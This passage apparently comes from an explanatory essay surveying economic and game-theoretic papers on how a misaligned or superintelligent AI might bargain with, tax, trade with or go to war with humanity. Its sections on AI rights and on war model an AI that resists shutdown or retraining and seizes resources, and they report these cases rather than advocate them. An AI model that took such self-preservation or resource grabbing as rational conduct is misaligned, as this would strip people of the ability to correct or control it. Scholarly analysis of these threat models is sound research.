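Mohseni simulated selection on the path described earlier, starting with a population in which 80% of the AIs gave human well-being a weight of at least 0.99. Average human well-being fell below its old level three quarters of the way along the path with no selection, 68% of the way with slow selection, and 29% of the way with fast selection.

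These results depend on variants spreading according to how much they keep. AI companies decide which models to copy and which to retire, and customers can abandon a model, so the process may be closer to breeding farm animals than to natural selection. Mohseni counts such decisions as sanctions. These decisions protect humans only while the people making them can tell the variants apart.

### Why a selfish AI might not take everything

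The economist Henry Thompson reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. He accepts that a superintelligent AI may want ever more resources and care nothing for humans, then asks why it might still not take everything. In his example, the AI wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. He considers four situations, each worse for humans than the last.

In the first model, humans can still punish theft, and the AI buys the zinc if it believes they would. Suppose humans would lose 10 from a theft. They will punish it if they lose 6 by doing so but not if they lose 12, so the AI trades in the first case and steals in the second. Their ability to do harm is what protects them, as in Fearon's model of war.

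In the second, humans cannot punish the AI but can move some of their production to a rival AI. Suppose the local AI can get 100 by taking everything this year, but only 20 in each later year, because people have left. If it takes less, it can get 60 every year. Taking less is better if

discount factor × (100 − 20) ≥ 100 − 60,

which is true when the discount factor is at least 0.5. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less from people than they would lose by staying. If every AI took everything, moving would not help.

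In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The AI still does better by taxing them than by robbing them if robbed people would produce less and the same condition holds. If the AI could still get 50 a year from people it had robbed, instead of 20, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.8 for taxing to do at least as well. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed training AIs to care only about the short term to prevent them from seeking power, but he warns that this could make a powerful AI more likely to steal.

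Thompson borrows the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on his subjects' output has a selfish reason to let them prosper. Thompson accepts that his argument also covers an AI that enslaves people, which would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if that increased what it could take. By the same reasoning, it would have no motive to look after anyone whose work would never make up for the resources used to support them.

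In the fourth situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can protect themselves by producing no more than they need to survive, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc must then pay in advance. Suppose the zinc would be worth 80 to it after subtracting the payment, and it could get 50 by using its effort elsewhere. It pays if its discount factor for the delay before delivery is at least 50/80, or about 0.63, and otherwise leaves humans at subsistence level. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

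Humans have something the AI wants in all four situations. In the first, they own the zinc and can protect it by punishing the AI. In the other three, the AI holds back because it wants zinc that people have not yet produced. If humans had 100 units of zinc and could never produce more, a trapped population would gain nothing by offering to work or threatening to stop. An AI that wanted the zinc would take all 100 units at once, however patient it was.

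Thompson uses comparative advantage to defend the assumption that humans will keep producing. An AI that is better than humans at making zinc may still leave that work to them because it has more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing spacecraft. Mohseni replies that this shows human work is worth something, but not that it is worth as much as the resources people need. If human work added 2% to the AI's output, the AI would spend at most 2% of its resources to keep people working. Smith's argument for well-paid jobs has an exception for the same reason. If energy can be turned into computing, the AI may gain more by using the energy itself than by letting people have it.

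Thompson briefly considers an AI that supplies all its own needs and wants nothing that humans have. It would not bother to steal, but its pollution might still harm humans. He suggests that they could pay it to pollute less, and would have more reason to pay as the harm grew. But they could pay only with something the AI wanted, and he has assumed that it does not want their resources. H has the same problem when A wants to flood its meadow.

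### Rights that make trade possible

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look at an earlier stage, when AI systems have roughly human abilities and either side could seriously hurt the other. Under present law an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. They represent the choice with these payoffs, in which the first number in each cell is for humans and the second is for the AI:

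| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and they note that other assumptions could produce a game in which peace is easier to reach.

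Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, since it already expects humans to shut it down. A promise not to shut it down would not help either, because humans might break the promise as AI improved. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then cure a disease in exchange for computing power, and both sides would gain. Courts could not enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue, but they could enforce millions of small exchanges. An attack would end this trade, and fines could also deter an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose.

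With the numbers in the table, peace can hold if each side expects future trade to be worth at least 2,000 more than leaving the other alone without trading, because neither would then gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Mutual attack is still possible, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If trade with one side is worth nothing, as with H, contract rights change nothing for the other side.

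Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into those that humans can reliably control, those of moderate power, and those that could reliably defeat humanity, and they propose rights only for the middle group. But they define that group very broadly, and think comparative advantage could keep even some superintelligent systems in it for a long time. Mohseni argues that the gains from trade shrink to nothing as the AI becomes independent, so the rights would stop protecting humans at that point. Any law that still bound the AI would have to be enforced by another AI that cared about humans or by a constraint built into the AI itself, and Mohseni counts both as forms of the alignment problem.

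### When bargaining ends in war

Bargaining can also break down while humans are still strong. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human power. In that model, both sides would prefer some peaceful division to a war.

He expects three problems to make such a division harder to reach than it is between countries:

- The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If the AI puts its own chance at 70% and humans put it at 40%, the AI will demand at least 56% of the resources and humans at least 48%, which adds up to more than there is. Nobody has seen such a war, and test scores for AI systems do not translate into chances of victory.
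- The AI's power may grow quickly and in sudden jumps, so humans may prefer to fight early. Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and humans who let it improve itself would make it stronger.
- The two sides may lack shared limits once a war starts. Human armies can spare each other's cities or refrain from using gas because each side has cities and soldiers to protect. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities.

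Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and increasing trade between humans and AIs. He also raises the idea of giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

He leaves out AIs that are far stronger than humans, because the losses from fighting shrink as the gap in power widens. People do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. War with such an AI might become unlikely only because humans would have so little left to bargain over. Mohseni's question of how well humans live under a peaceful agreement then matters more than whether the peace holds.

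### Which assumptions divide the authors

The papers differ more over which facts to expect and what counts as a good result than over how bargaining works. Suppose human work adds 5% to the AI's output, and people need 3% of the resources to keep working and 10% to live as well as they did before AI. Suppose also that people cannot hurt the AI or move elsewhere, and that the AI has nearly all the bargaining power.

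In Thompson's model, a patient AI would leave people about 3% and take the rest. Humanity would survive, which is what Thompson set out to show. Mohseni's model predicts much the same division, but Mohseni counts it as a failure because human well-being would be 0.26, compared with 0.63 before AI. Salib and Goldstein could point out that trade would still be worth 2% of the AI's output to it, though that would prevent an attack only if the AI gained less than that by attacking.

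They differ more over how long human work will remain worth what it takes to support people. Thompson assumes that it does throughout his main model, and Salib and Goldstein think it may remain so for much longer than many people expect. Mohseni assumes that it eventually won't, but accepts that a steady supply of new tasks for humans could prevent this. Humans in that model could then benefit from exchange indefinitely, as long as their work was worth more than the share they needed and they had enough bargaining power to get that share.

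An AI's endless desire for resources has opposite effects depending on whether people still produce something it needs. Thompson thinks the desire restrains the AI, because robbing productive people reduces what it can take later. In Mohseni's model, once people produce nothing the AI needs, the same desire makes any land or energy they use a loss to it. If the AI's wants were limited, Thompson's reason for it to protect workers would be weaker, but an AI with a little concern for people could more easily support those who no longer work.
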